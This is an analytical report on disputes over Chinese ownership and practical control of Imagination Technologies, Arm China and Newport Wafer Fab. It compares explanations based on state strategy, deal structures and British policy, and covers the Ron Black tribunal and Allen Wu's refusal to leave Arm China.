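# Imagination Technologies, Arm China and Newport Wafer Fab: three disputes over Chinese control of chip companies

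## The three companies and the competing explanations

Between 2017 and 2022, three chip businesses with British roots became the subject of disputes over Chinese control. Imagination Technologies, of Kings Langley in Hertfordshire, designs graphics processors, the part of a chip that draws images on a screen. Arm China is the joint venture that sells the processor designs of Arm, a Cambridge company, to customers in China. Newport Wafer Fab is a chip factory in South Wales. Chinese investors or Chinese-owned companies acquired all or most of each business, and each acquisition led to a dispute over who was in charge or what the new owners wanted.

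| Company | Deal | Owners after the deal | What set off the dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination Technologies | November 2017: Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm, bought the whole company for £550m | A Canyon Bridge fund, 99% of it Chinese state money | 2020: China Reform, a state investment company, tried to appoint four directors | China Reform backed down; Canyon Bridge still owned the company in October 2026 |
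| Arm China | 2018: Arm sold a majority of its Chinese subsidiary, which became a joint venture | Chinese-led investors (majority) and Arm (minority) | 2020: Allen Wu, the chief executive, refused to leave when the board voted to remove him | A new management replaced Wu in 2022 |
| Newport Wafer Fab | July 2021: Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, raised its stake from 14% to 100% | Nexperia, a subsidiary of Wingtech of China | The purchase itself | November 2022: ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% |

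### Designs, factories and know-how

Much of the argument depends on what could be taken from each company, which differs between a company that sells chip designs and one that runs a factory.

Imagination's and Arm's main business is licensing chip intellectual property (chip IP), the designs and know-how for parts of a chip. A maker of phone chips might license a central processor from Arm and a graphics processor from Imagination, combine them with its own circuits, and pay a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan to make the chip. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), customers typically sign for several years, pay for the designs, and then owe a royalty on every chip that contains them. Because Arm can license one design to many customers, it can charge each of them a fraction of what they would spend on developing their own. More than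 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 ran on Arm's designs, and Arm's revenue that year was $4.92 billion. It began offering finished chips only in March 2026.

A company that licenses its designs to a few big customers is vulnerable to losing any one of them. Imagination supplied graphics designs for Apple's mobile devices for more than a decade, until Apple said in 2017 that it would use its own. Imagination's share price collapsed, and Canyon Bridge bought the company later that year. Apple signed a new licence in 2020, but *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future* (Ingham, 2026) reported that revenue fell by 39.7% in 2025, to $65.1 million, mainly because Imagination had lost a long-term customer, apparently Apple again. Arm similarly depends on Arm China, which it lists among five customers that together provide about 57% of its revenue.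 eeNews Europe's *Farewell Cortex as ARM looks to product rebranding and China risks* put the venture's share at 17%. Arm therefore had a strong reason to keep the venture trading even while it quarrelled with the man running it.

Licensing also makes it harder to tell whether technology left Britain. Technology transfer means passing designs, documents or engineers' know-how to another company, lawfully or not, and a licensor routinely does some of this. *Semiconductors in the UK* (Owen, 2022), written for the think tank Policy Exchange, put China's share of Imagination's revenue at about 35%, roughly the same as the United States' share; Ingham's figure for China is 18%. A Chinese chip containing an Imagination graphics processor may therefore show only that somebody paid for a licence. Critics fear a transfer that would enable the customer to design the next generation without the licensor.

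A customer that wants to change a chip design needs people who know which earlier versions failed and why. The design file shows only what the engineers settled on, and patents are public documents that give their owner a right to sue. The BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology* (November 2025) attributes Imagination's value to the expertise its engineers had built up over decades. Arm warns its shareholders that its future success depends largely on keeping its key managers and technical staff.

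Newport runs a chip factory, or fab. A fab starts with a thin disc of silicon or another material, called a wafer. It deposits layers on the wafer and uses light to print circuits, then tests the individual chips and cuts out the good ones. *The semiconductor industry in the UK* (2022), a House of Commons inquiry by the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, reports that building and running a fab of reasonable size for older silicon or for other materials typically costs £50 million to £100 million in Britain, while a fab for the most advanced silicon chips costs around $20 billion. No British fab is in that advanced class, and most use equipment that produces circuits several times coarser than that class requires.

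The expertise around a fab would be worth more to a foreign government than old machines. Fabs are uneconomic to move, and the people who know how to run one tend to stay nearby, as do suppliers and university groups. One witness told the committee that this expertise was "very sticky". Around Newport it included work on compound semiconductors, chips made from combinations of elements such as gallium and nitrogen, which handle high power and high temperatures better than silicon. When ministers ordered Nexperia to sell, they cited risks involving this kind of know-how.

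### Ownership and practical control

To own a company is to own its shares, while practical control is the power to decide what the company does, whoever owns the shares. Owners usually have practical control because shareholders elect directors and directors appoint the chief executive, but a contract or a rule of company law can give that control to someone else.

An investment fund deliberately separates funding from control. The limited partner supplies the money and is meant to be passive, while the general partner manages the fund and makes the decisions. In the fund that bought Imagination, the general partner, Canyon Bridge of California, held 1%, and the limited partner, Yitai Capital, owned by several Chinese state firms, held 99%. Judged by the source of the money, Imagination was Chinese from the day of the sale, although the decision rights belonged, at least on paper, to a Californian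 manager.

Chinese law lets one registered person, the legal representative, bind a company by his or her acts. A document also binds the company once it carries the registered company seal, or chop. A legal representative who holds the seal can therefore keep running a company against the wishes of most of its owners, as Allen Wu did when he refused to leave Arm China.

Newport is the simplest of the three on this point, though even there Nexperia's influence at first exceeded its share of ownership. Owen describes a July 2019 agreement under which Nexperia invested in Newport and received 14% of the shares, a fixed proportion of the factory's capacity, and the right to buy the other 86% if Newport got into financial difficulty. From July 2021 Nexperia owned all of Newport and plainly ran the factory. The argument then shifted from who controlled Newport to whether Wingtech or the Chinese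 state could direct Nexperia, which insists that it is a European company and that Chinese ownership has not affected its business policy.

### Chinese state strategy

One explanation treats all three deals as products of a single policy. A veteran of the early British chip industry argued this bluntly in an opinion article for the Center for European Policy Analysis in the week of the Newport sale. He says the Chinese government has understood the strategic value of chips much better than the British government has, and that Chinese companies get the chip IP they lack in several ways. Mostly they license it, on terms that let them take ownership and develop it further. They also buy the Western companies that hold it, at a low price if they can, and he calls the reported £63 million for Newport "bargain-basement". They press companies that want to trade in China into joint ventures, which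 is how he explains Arm China. He says they steal the IP when these methods fail.

This account is appealing because it treats a purchase in Wales and a joint venture in China as two means to one end. It is also a polemic, and it gets at least one fact wrong. It describes Nvidia, the American chip designer, as the majority owner of Arm, but Nvidia had only agreed to buy the company and later abandoned the deal after regulators opposed it.

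Better evidence comes from AidData, a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. In *Beijing’s UK Lending Operations*, Parks, Fedorochko and colleagues (2025) counted $59.9 billion that Chinese state-owned creditors committed to projects and activities in the UK between 2000 and 2023, at 2023 prices. The UK received more than any other G7 country, both per person and relative to the size of its economy. Lending surged in 2015, the year Beijing adopted Made in China 2025, a plan for 70% self-sufficiency in ten high-tech sectors. When Chinese companies tried to buy British ones with such loans, 96% of the attempts by value succeeded, compared with 77.5% across all high-income countries.

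The BBC reported the total as £45 billion of investment, which could mislead readers because the figure counts loan commitments. One nuclear power station, Hinkley Point C, received 26% of the money and accounts for $11.04 billion of the $13.87 billion committed in the peak year, 2016. Loans for mergers and acquisitions came to $14.3 billion, and 62% of that supported purchases in sensitive sectors, which include energy infrastructure and minerals as well as chips. Imagination is in the data because the Canyon Bridge fund made an interest-free loan of $756.3 million to its own subsidiary to pay for the company. State money was certainly involved in the purchase, but the loan is not evidence of who chose the target.

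Parks and colleagues are more careful than the CEPA writer. They think that some Chinese deals threatened national security, that others, such as the loan-financed purchases of PizzaExpress and Weetabix, were ordinary business, and that regulators have trouble telling them apart. The timing of the surge in lending is also ambiguous, because it followed a British invitation as well as a Chinese plan. In October 2015 Xi Jinping made a state visit to London, and the two governments announced a "golden era" in their relations.

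### Ownership structures, company law and private interests

A second explanation is that the disputes arose from how lawyers and managers had structured the deals, which could have caused them even without a plan in Beijing. The fund that owned Imagination could keep its main investor passive only as long as that investor accepted the role. Arm China, a joint venture, gave its chief executive legal powers that a board vote could not immediately take away. Newport Wafer Fab was short of cash and had promised a customer the right to buy it. On this view, such arrangements make a fight likely whatever the owners' nationality when executives and investors have money or positions to protect.

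This explanation has no equivalent of the CEPA article, so readers have to piece it together from the details of the cases. The most relevant general evidence is a study by researchers at the University of Sussex and King's College London. It appeared in a journal as Rolf, Baines and colleagues, *The geographies and geopolitics of industrial policy*, and Welstead (2024) summarised it for Sussex in *Experts warn UK semiconductor firms are at risk from global trade war*. The researchers traced the shareholders of 61 major UK chip firms and found Chinese investors in 36, more than previously known. Joseph Baines of King's described this as wider investment "but not coordinated control".

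That counts against the strongest form of the state-strategy view, in which every purchase serves a single plan. It counts for less against a weaker form, because shareholdings are a poor guide to practical control. A Chinese investor's holdings would look scattered in such data if it owned a few per cent of 35 firms, even if it had a decisive say in one of them. Rolf and Baines worry that American investors hold on average 27.5% of these firms, more than British investors do, and that Washington might press firms with both American and Chinese ties to cut the Chinese ones. They do not argue that bad governance caused the disputes.

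### British weakness and a security law

According to the remaining explanation, the disputes arose because Britain failed to finance or plan for its chip companies and then used security law to make up for it. Some people accept the claim about finance and planning but not the one about security law.

One explanation is the UK's failure to plan. Soft Machines' blog post *What should the UK do about semiconductors?* dates the damage to the 1980s, when the UK "essentially opted out of the race". A companion post calls for a properly funded industrial strategy, kept up over decades, to build large innovative firms under British ownership and control. Owen agrees that the industry got little attention in Westminster or Whitehall for many years, and records that the Johnson government declined to provide the £48 million that British firms needed to take part in a European microelectronics programme.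 But he doubts that chips suit a separate strategy, and would leave most choices of technology to private companies. The CEPA writer blames British politicians almost as much as he blames China, so one person can hold more than one of these explanations.

In the Centre for European Reform's *The UK needs a chips strategy* (2022), Zach Meyers focuses on the National Security and Investment Act, which came into force in January 2022 and lets ministers review, restrict or undo acquisitions. Meyers thinks ministers may have used it on Newport out of political expediency and in the hope of steering the factory towards compound semiconductors. He argues that Newport had no technology that China lacked, and that an order 18 months after the sale came too late if the real fear was leakage. He also doubts the industrial reasoning, because Britain's best chip companies design chips and work with manufacturers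 abroad. He would prefer stable policy and protection for British chip IP to a fight over factories, which is quite different from what Soft Machines wants.

Ministers reject the charge of substitution. They say the Act concerns only national security and is not a tool of industrial policy. The Commons business committee had reservations about the speed of some reviews but thought the Act's purpose was sound. Meyers infers motive from circumstances, and he words the inference cautiously. The other half of the argument, neglect, fits the years of the disputes better than the present. The UK government's *Semiconductor sector study 2026* (2026) records greater public support since a national strategy appeared in 2023, and a 16% rise in grants and fundraising, to £1.73 billion, since the previous study in 2024.

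### What would decide between them

Who held practical control helps distinguish between the explanations. If state strategy drove events, state companies or officials should have made the key decisions, such as choosing directors or saying where engineers should work. If the structures were to blame, fund managers and executives with their own interests, some at odds with Beijing's, should have made them. Imagination and Arm China offer the best tests because the people giving orders at both companies were not the formal owners.

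The BBC reported that Imagination's technology went to China after 2020, and Imagination replied that its licensing had always complied with export and trade law. Both statements can be true, since a lawful licence also transfers technology. Choosing between the explanations would require evidence about know-how: who trained whom, which documents went with the designs, and whether the recipients could then work without help.

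The lending figures are weaker evidence than they appear that intervention helped. Parks and colleagues report that Chinese state lending for acquisitions in the UK averaged $979 million a year before the Act took effect and $311 million in 2022 and 2023, a fall of 68%. The earlier average cannot cover every year from 2000 to 2021, because that would imply more than $21 billion of such loans, and they report a total of only $14.3 billion. Averaged over all 22 years, the earlier loans come to about $620 million a year, which makes the fall about half. Chinese overseas investment peaked worldwide in 2016 and 2017, well before the Act, so the Act may not have caused even this smaller fall.

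## Did the Chinese state control Imagination Technologies?

Chinese state money paid for Imagination, but investors in a private equity fund are not supposed to run the companies it buys. Whether the state had practical control depends on how much influence its investment gave it over Canyon Bridge, which managed the fund and whose three partners sat on Imagination's board.

### From Lattice to Imagination

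Before buying Imagination, Canyon Bridge tried to buy Lattice Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Oregon. The bid was reviewed by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Lattice Semiconductor (2017) announced that CFIUS and the companies had failed to agree on safeguards, so CFIUS had passed the decision to the president. Donald Trump blocked the deal on 13 September 2017. The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017) names the buyers as Canyon Bridge Fund I, its investor Yitai Capital of Hong Kong, and Yitai's parent in mainland China, China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVC).

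The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision Regarding Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* listed four risks in the deal. Two of them, to the American chip supply and to the American government as a user of Lattice's products, were specific to Lattice. The other two, that intellectual property might pass to the buyer and that the Chinese government had supported the deal, applied equally to Imagination. Ron Black, who became Imagination's chief executive in 2019, told MPs that CFIUS had called Canyon Bridge an agent of the Chinese Communist party, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). Neither White House document uses such words.

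Nine days after Trump's order, Imagination Technologies (2017) announced that it had agreed to a takeover by the same fund and that it would sell MIPS, its central processor business, to a Californian venture capital firm for $65 million. The investment magazine Shares described the MIPS sale as a clever way around American objections to Chinese ownership of advanced technology.

The takeover closed in early November. Canyon Bridge (2017) reported paying 182 pence a share, about 47% more than the price before Imagination put itself up for sale, and winning 99.62% shareholder approval. It has since told the BBC that only it and its advisers found and led the deal. If so, Beijing did not pick the target, though this is the buyer's own account.

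British ministers had few powers to stop such a sale in 2017 and accepted assurances instead. Ray Bingham, a founding partner of Canyon Bridge who became Imagination's executive chairman, says he promised the culture secretary, Karen Bradley, that the headquarters and workforce would stay in Britain. An MP later asked him to turn the promises into a legal undertaking, and he said only that Canyon Bridge could consider it.

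### The 99% investor

Yitai held 99% of the fund, and CVC owned all of Yitai. China Reform, the state investment company at the centre of the later dispute, was CVC's largest shareholder, with 35.29%. An insurer, two China Construction Bank companies and a Shenzhen investment company owned the rest of CVC. On 5 May 2020, at a hearing for the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO’s role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020), Bingham told MPs that China Reform held 99% of the fund. Imagination afterwards wrote to correct this.

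The correction weakens the claim that one state body owned Imagination, though the money was no less Chinese or official, since Imagination's own takeover documents had described Yitai as a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Zadro, Tebbitt and Burke (2025) write in *How China's State Council Acquired British Semiconductor IP* that the company was owned by China Reform, which answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. But China Reform provided only about a third of the money, so to control the company it would have needed the other shareholders to follow its lead or not oppose it. They may well have done so, since Bingham himself described the investors as "led by China Reform".

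He also said that as limited partners they had no say in Imagination's governance or in the choice of its managers and directors. In his evidence of May 2026, Black explained how such an investor might still get its way. A private equity manager typically earns a yearly fee of about 2% of the money investors have committed, plus a fifth of any profit. Most managers raise money from many investors and spread it over many companies, so no single investor can threaten their income, but Canyon Bridge had in effect one investor and one company. Black used a round figure of $1 billion for the fund, on which a 2% fee comes to $20 million a year for a firm of three partners. The fee would still be about $15 million if based on the purchase price, which *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer* (Meyer, 2017) put at $744 million.

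A partner who stands to lose that much has good reason to do what the investor asks. Black says this happened and that the investors "would just turn off the management fees when they wanted something different". He gave the committee no dates or sums, and he said his percentages were the usual ones in the industry, so he may not have known Canyon Bridge's actual terms. But Bingham's evidence supports him on the structure. Canyon Bridge's only other investment in 2020 was a small stake in a start-up, and Imagination made up 95% of the value of its holdings.

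### Beijing, the four directors and Black's dismissal

Black says that China Reform approached him directly in 2019. He says its people arranged to meet him in a Beijing teahouse late on a Sunday night, with nobody from Canyon Bridge present. This was unusual, because a chief executive normally sees a fund's investors about once a year, for a short presentation. According to Black, they asked him to work for China Reform, transfer the knowledge of Imagination's British engineers to Chinese engineers, and then lay off the British ones. He says they told him he would make a lot of money, but he refused.

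If this is accurate, it is the clearest sign of a state plan in any of the three disputes. The account rests on Black's word. He is not a neutral witness, because he fought the company in court for years, but he has told the story consistently to the BBC and to MPs, and says he also gave it in evidence to the tribunal. China Reform did not comment when the BBC asked about his allegations.

Bingham told MPs in 2020 that no operations, staff or property had moved to China. He said that Black had begun carrying out an early plan to expand there, with a university programme and more engineers to support customers. Core research stayed where it was, although Bingham supposed that some might go to China eventually. Sir Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive who was critical of the new owners, also thought that no technology had probably been transferred by then. The disagreement about the period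 before May 2020 is therefore over what China Reform wanted, with little dispute about what had left Britain.

In the autumn of 2019 China Reform began pressing for seats on the board. It proposed four directors, three of them its own people and the fourth an Australian from outside the group. The board then consisted of Bingham and his partners John Kao and Peter Kuo, so the four could have outvoted them. Bingham considered the candidates credible and mentioned experience at Goldman Sachs and commercial banks, while Black told the BBC that they had no understanding of semiconductors.

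Black says he warned his local MP, another MP known for a hard line on China, and the intelligence agency GCHQ, and that none of them acted. He resigned on 6 April 2020, along with several other executives. One of them, chief technical officer John Rayfield, gave a commercial reason for leaving. He thought a company with China Reform's people on its board would struggle to sell designs in the United States. American customers could be put off by the board's membership whatever Beijing's intentions were.

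The resignations got attention that Black's warnings had not. In a letter to Black on 7 April, Tugendhat (2020), who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, announced an inquiry and asked what the new directors were for. ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reported that the security agencies were following events. Oliver Dowden, now the culture secretary, also raised the matter with Canyon Bridge. Bingham described the government's intervention as conversations with Dowden's office. His lawyers had advised that the company probably ought to tell ministers about new directors, but he knew of no clear rule requiring it. China Reform backed down about a day before the board was due to meet, by Tugendhat's estimate. On 13 April Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020) confirmed in writing that the board changes would not go ahead, and that Imagination still employed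 about 550 people in Britain, as it had in 2017.

By then they had dismissed Black. The directors had agreed orally to let him withdraw his resignation and had told staff that it was "business as usual", but they reconsidered while he was asking for written confirmation on 7 and 8 April. Bingham dismissed him by telephone on 10 April, without an investigation, hearing or appeal. The company also dismissed Black's wife, who worked there.

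Bingham argued that the retreat over the directors proved that he and his partners were "fully in charge". It proves little, because a manager who took orders from China Reform would also have retreated once ministers, MPs and senior staff objected. At the same hearing, he conceded that the initiative for the appointments was "certainly" China Reform's, which is hard to reconcile with China Reform having no say in choosing directors.

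A better argument against Chinese control is that China Reform wanted the four board seats. If it could already direct three partners through their fees, it had little need to outvote them. Black says the investors tried to take over the board because he would not do as they asked. That is plausible, but the partners could have replaced him without four new directors, and within days they did. Most likely, China Reform had influence, found it insufficient, tried to turn it into formal control and failed.

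### What the tribunal decided

Black brought a claim against the company, the three partners and others at an employment tribunal in Watford. The tribunal found in his favour in a judgment dated 5 December 2024, which it issued in redacted form the following month. It held that he was dismissed mainly because he had made protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing that UK employment law forbids employers to punish workers for making.

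The remedy hearing followed in January 2026. The Employment Tribunals' *Judgment* (2026) of 26 January awarded Black US$1,997,257 for automatic unfair dismissal and for other harm he suffered because of the disclosures. Black told MPs that he had put his losses at $257 million, so he received less than 1% of that. Much of the gap arises because the tribunal thought he would have left within six months anyway and limited his losses to that period. It also raised the financial award by 25%, the legal maximum, because the company had followed no disciplinary procedure.

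The tribunal then deducted 20% for Black's own part in his dismissal. The Employment Tribunals' *Judgment* (2026) of 6 March explains more fully that he had co-ordinated the executives' resignations, brought the company bad publicity and set the directors against one another. The tribunal treated this conduct as a secondary reason for the dismissal, and one the company could have overcome, because Bingham had at first been willing to keep him.

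Bingham changed his mind. The tribunal concluded that he had misjudged his two colleagues and joined them partly to keep the board united and partly "due to pressure from China Reform". Twenty-five days after the dismissal, Bingham told MPs he knew of no case in which the Chinese investors had taken part in decisions that belonged to management or the board. The tribunal's finding contradicts him on the most important such decision, the choice of chief executive.

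Even so, pressure on one director does not amount to control. Kuo had wanted Black out for some time, at least partly because Black's disclosures were about him, and Kao had lost faith in Black over the resignations. Two of the three directors therefore had their own reasons to remove Black, and he might have lost his job even if China Reform had said nothing.

The tribunal decided why the directors dismissed Black, but it did not have to decide whether anyone later moved technology to China. UK-China Transparency, a research group, asked for the case documents, partly to study the Chinese government's role in the technology industry. The judge refused for a second time in the Employment Tribunals' *Judgment* (2026) of 8 May, because that purpose went far beyond helping the public to understand the court's decision. The documents might not have answered the question anyway, since the tribunal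 noted that Imagination's board had worked informally and kept no record of its meetings.

### The licences to Moore Threads and Biren

By then, UK-China Transparency had made the most specific allegation of technology transfer. In December 2024 it reported on licences that Imagination had sold to two Chinese designers of graphics processors, Moore Threads and Biren Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*, the group accused Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping to pass on key technology that the Chinese government, military and secret services could use. Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China’s backdoor to AI tech?* reported that the deals included arrangements for technology transfer and training as well as the designs.

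The allegation depends heavily on two former insiders. Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* reported that Imagination confirmed both licences but rejected the claim about their purpose. Both deals came before the United States put the two customers on a trade blacklist in 2023, so the listing does not show that Imagination broke any rule when it signed. Imagination has told the BBC that its technology is not used in military products. UK-China Transparency's point, at least in these summaries, concerns what the technology could do. Bingham had already accepted in 2020 that someone could misuse it, though he thought this would take a great deal of time and money.

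How much the customers learned is still disputed. Black described to MPs in 2020 how a licence can grow into a full transfer. He spoke about the industry in general because his contract barred him from discussing Imagination. A customer first buys the right to use a design, which it would find very hard to modify or improve. It then pays separately for help with the source code, and after that for training, because its own engineers are not expert enough. Finally, some of the licensor's key staff go to work for the customer. Each step can be lawful and have a commercial reason, yet by the end the customer may be able to develop the next design alone.

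The reported training would take the Moore Threads and Biren deals some way along this path, but it is hard to say how far without the contracts. Export controls might not have covered the deals. Bingham said in 2020 that nearly all of Imagination's licences fell outside them, because the designs were for phones, tablets and games.

Even proof of a full transfer would not establish who wanted it. China Reform had a motive, if Black is right about the teahouse. But Imagination was losing money and had come to depend on Apple, and its owners had said from the start that they meant to grow in Asia. A company in that position might sell generous licences and training to Chinese customers without any instruction from the Chinese government. Black told MPs in 2026 that UK-China Transparency had found people who took part in the kind of transfer he had refused to carry out. Their testimony could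 settle what was taught, but showing that the state ordered the transfer would require evidence from inside Canyon Bridge or China Reform.

### Imagination in 2026

Canyon Bridge has since tried to sell Imagination. UKTN's *Chipmaker Imagination Technologies put up for sale as Chinese owners seek exit* (2025) reported in January that Canyon Bridge was thought to have hired the investment bank Lazard to find a buyer. Canyon Bridge later withdrew the company from sale, blaming poor market conditions, and in October 2026 Imagination said that no sale was under active consideration. The attempt fits what Bingham told MPs in 2020, that his firm would hold Imagination until it could sell at a profit. It is weaker evidence about China Reform's aims, because Chinese licensees would keep anything they had already learned even if Imagination were sold.

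A buyer would now get a much smaller business. Telecompaper's *Imagination Technologies revenue hit by end of long-term contract* reports that revenue fell to $65.1 million in 2025, with licensing down $44.5 million and royalties up $1.6 million. Ingham reported that about 31% of the remaining revenue comes from the United States and 18% from China. The plan to grow in China has therefore not made the company dependent on Chinese customers.

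The fall left Imagination without enough cash to meet the conditions of a $100 million loan that Fortress, an American investment firm, had made in July 2024, and Imagination's accounts warned of "material uncertainty" over its future. Canyon Bridge put in another $37 million during 2026. The company says that trading has improved since the start of the year and that it has signed a long-term deal in consumer devices. Fortress can convert its loan into shares, so it could become a part-owner of Imagination alongside Canyon Bridge, the Chinese-financed fund.

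## Did Arm lose its Chinese venture to China or to one executive?

At Imagination, a Chinese state investor tried and failed to put its own people on the board. At Arm China, Chinese-led investors already held a majority, and in June 2020 the biggest of them joined Arm in dismissing the chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu stayed for almost two more years, denying practical control to the Chinese investors as well as to Arm.

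### What Arm sold in 2018

SoftBank, the Japanese group that bought Arm in 2016, wanted it to grow quickly in China. In April 2018 Arm sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary to a consortium led by Hopu Investment, a Chinese private equity firm. SemiAnalysis' August 2021 article *The Semiconductor Heist Of The Century* puts the price at $775 million and calls it paltry. Some of the money came from governments. Che's *Power struggle at China joint venture of chip designer Arm continues* lists the state-backed China Investment Corporation and the Silk Road Fund among the buyers, and TechNode adds Temasek, Singapore's state investment firm.

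Most reports say Arm kept 49% of the venture. The venture's registration showed a direct holding of 47.33% in 2020, according to TechNode, while Arm's accounts put it at 48.2%. On any of these figures, Arm was the largest shareholder but could not outvote the others combined.

The venture was valuable because of its licence. According to Arm's prospectus for its September 2023 stock market listing, Arm China has exclusive rights to sublicense Arm's designs to Chinese customers, and almost all of Arm's revenue from China comes through it. The licence forbids Arm China to develop microprocessor cores, the central part of Arm's business. Arm China needs Arm's consent to adapt its designs, but may develop other kinds of chip IP on its own.

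Arm said at the time that the deal would expand its opportunities in China. The Wire China explains that foreign companies often accept majority local ownership because it makes selling to Chinese state-owned enterprises easier. Clarke (2023), in *Arm IPO filing reveals depth of Chinese risk*, writes that Arm was "presumably under pressure" from the Chinese government. He offers no evidence of a demand, and Arm may have agreed to the deal without one. If state-owned customers prefer suppliers with local owners, a foreign company can give up its majority for commercial reasons and still be responding to government policy.

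### The allegations about Alphatecture

Wu had run Arm's business in China since 2014 and became chief executive of the joint venture when it began. The South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture* describes him as a US citizen with an MBA from the University of California. Arm investigated after a whistle-blower and several current and former employees complained about him. On 4 June 2020 the board voted to remove him, by seven votes to one according to SemiAnalysis.

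Arm and Hopu issued a joint statement accusing Wu of failing to disclose conflicts of interest and of breaking employee handbook rules. The main allegation concerned Alphatecture, his own investment fund. Data Center Dynamics reported the claim that Alphatecture had raised $100 million from companies that dealt with Arm China, and that it invested in companies that would benefit from cheaper Arm licences. According to SemiAnalysis, Wu allegedly offered customers discounts if they invested in the fund. Such discounts would have cost the venture's other shareholders money, as well as Arm, which receives a share of what the venture earns from its customers.

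Wu replied that Arm had known about Alphatecture and that nothing about it was improper. Arm was both the investigator and a party to the dispute, so its findings call for some caution. But Hopu also endorsed them, and the vote suggests that Hopu was not the only one to side with Arm. Under the terms in the 2023 prospectus, the holder of Arm's old stake may appoint only a minority of the directors. If the same rule applied in 2020 and eight directors voted, at least four of the seven votes against Wu came from directors Arm had not appointed.

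### How Wu stayed in charge

When Arm announced the dismissal the following week, Arm China replied on its official social media account that Wu was still chief executive and that business was normal. It also described itself, correctly, as an independent legal entity registered under Chinese law, which gave Wu an argument. Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, told the South China Morning Post that a company incorporated in China follows Chinese company law and its own by-laws, whatever terms apply to a foreign parent. Arm's own rules therefore could not remove Wu by themselves. But Zhou also said that boards appoint senior managers, and Arm China's board had voted to remove Wu.

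After the vote, the public register still named Wu as legal representative, and he refused to hand over the company seal. The directors chose two interim chief executives, Ken Phua and Phil Tang, but therefore had no ready way to make the company act on that choice. Anyone who needed a valid signature from Arm China, such as a customer or a court, still had to deal with Wu.

He used these powers against the people sent to replace him. Wu dismissed Tang for "serious irregularities", the same words Arm and Hopu had used about him. The board reinstated Tang and two other executives Wu had dismissed, and Arm China, under Wu, then sued all three. SemiAnalysis reports that he used company money to hire security guards who reported to him and kept Arm's representatives out of the offices. He also sued Arm China to have his dismissal declared illegal, and because he represented the company, he was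 in effect on both sides of the case.

Arm complained that Wu was frightening staff and cutting Chinese chip designers off from Arm's technical support. Withholding its designs would have been a poor way for Arm to retaliate, because that would have hurt those designers too. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that Arm China also refused an outside audit, which became one of the obstacles to Nvidia's planned purchase of Arm.

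### The settlement of April 2022

After the Nvidia deal collapsed, SoftBank prepared to list Arm on the stock market and needed to settle the matter. On 28 March 2022 Arm transferred its entire stake in the venture to Acetone, another SoftBank company. Futuriom's *Arm Reveals Good and Not-So-Good in IPO Document* (2023) gives the price as about $930 million. That valued the whole venture at roughly $1.9 billion, compared with $1.5 billion in the 2018 sale, but the price is weak evidence of how much damage Wu had done because SoftBank was on both sides of the deal. The Wire China says the transfer was meant to smooth the listing by ensuring that Arm's accounts did not include the venture as a subsidiary.

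A month later, on 29 April, Arm (2022) announced jointly with Hopu and SoftBank that the venture's board had voted unanimously for two new chief executives, Liu Renchen and Eric Chen. This time the Shenzhen authorities also registered Liu as legal representative and general manager, and issued him a new seal and business licence. According to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*, this was the difference from 2020. Once Liu was registered, Wu could no longer use the seal he held to act for the company.

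Wu did not accept this either. He claimed the registration was flawed, and his supporters, who still controlled Arm China's website and social media, published a letter of support with 430 purported staff signatures. It is hard to know whether the letter reflected staff opinion, because Wu had been the employees' boss for years, had dismissed executives who sided with Arm, and might have returned.

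From April 2022 Wu and companies he controlled brought several lawsuits in China challenging Arm China's governance and its board's actions. Arm reported in September 2023 that trial courts had decided every case completed so far in Arm China's favour, although Wu could still appeal. By then he was outside the company, and its lawyers no longer answered to him. Arm lists its lawsuits with Qualcomm, an American chip designer, among the risks in its 2026 annual report, but does not mention Wu's there.

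### Did the Chinese government want Wu to stay?

Someone who believes that the Chinese state wanted a domestic rival to Arm could see the delay in replacing Wu as quiet approval. Arm said in 2020 that the board was working with the government to resolve the dispute, yet almost 23 months passed between the first vote and Liu's registration. State funds had helped to buy the venture, so the government had an interest in the outcome and presumably could make its wishes known. At its own event in August 2021, Arm China presented itself as an independent, Chinese-owned company and the country's largest supplier of processor IP. Wu kept his post for another eight months.

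Legal caution could also explain the delay. SemiAnalysis, which was critical of Wu, expected that recovering the seal and licence would take years of legal proceedings and require the support of other investors and the courts. Wu was still the legal representative on paper, and he disputed the vote that had removed him. Officials who replaced him too quickly risked making a legal error, and they had no obvious reason to hurry for a British company with a Japanese owner.

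It is also hard to see what Beijing gained from Wu that it could not get from Arm. In 2019 he promised never to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington was trying to isolate. But the South China Morning Post's *SoftBank chip tech firm Arm says China joint venture CEO fired* noted that Arm itself was still supplying Huawei in June 2020. If Arm's complaint about technical support was accurate, the standoff harmed the Chinese chip designers a state strategy would be meant to help, as Arm argued to the government.

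Wu's American citizenship is limited evidence against state involvement, because a foreign citizen can serve a government's aims. The Chinese investors' conduct is stronger evidence. China Reform had opposed Imagination's managers, but Hopu publicly sided with Arm in 2020 and again in 2022. Tom's Hardware cites a *Financial Times* suggestion that transferring Arm's shares to Acetone may have helped win official co-operation. If so, the authorities may have wanted something in return for acting. That is speculation, and it would point more to bargaining over how the dispute ended than to a plan behind Wu's refusal.

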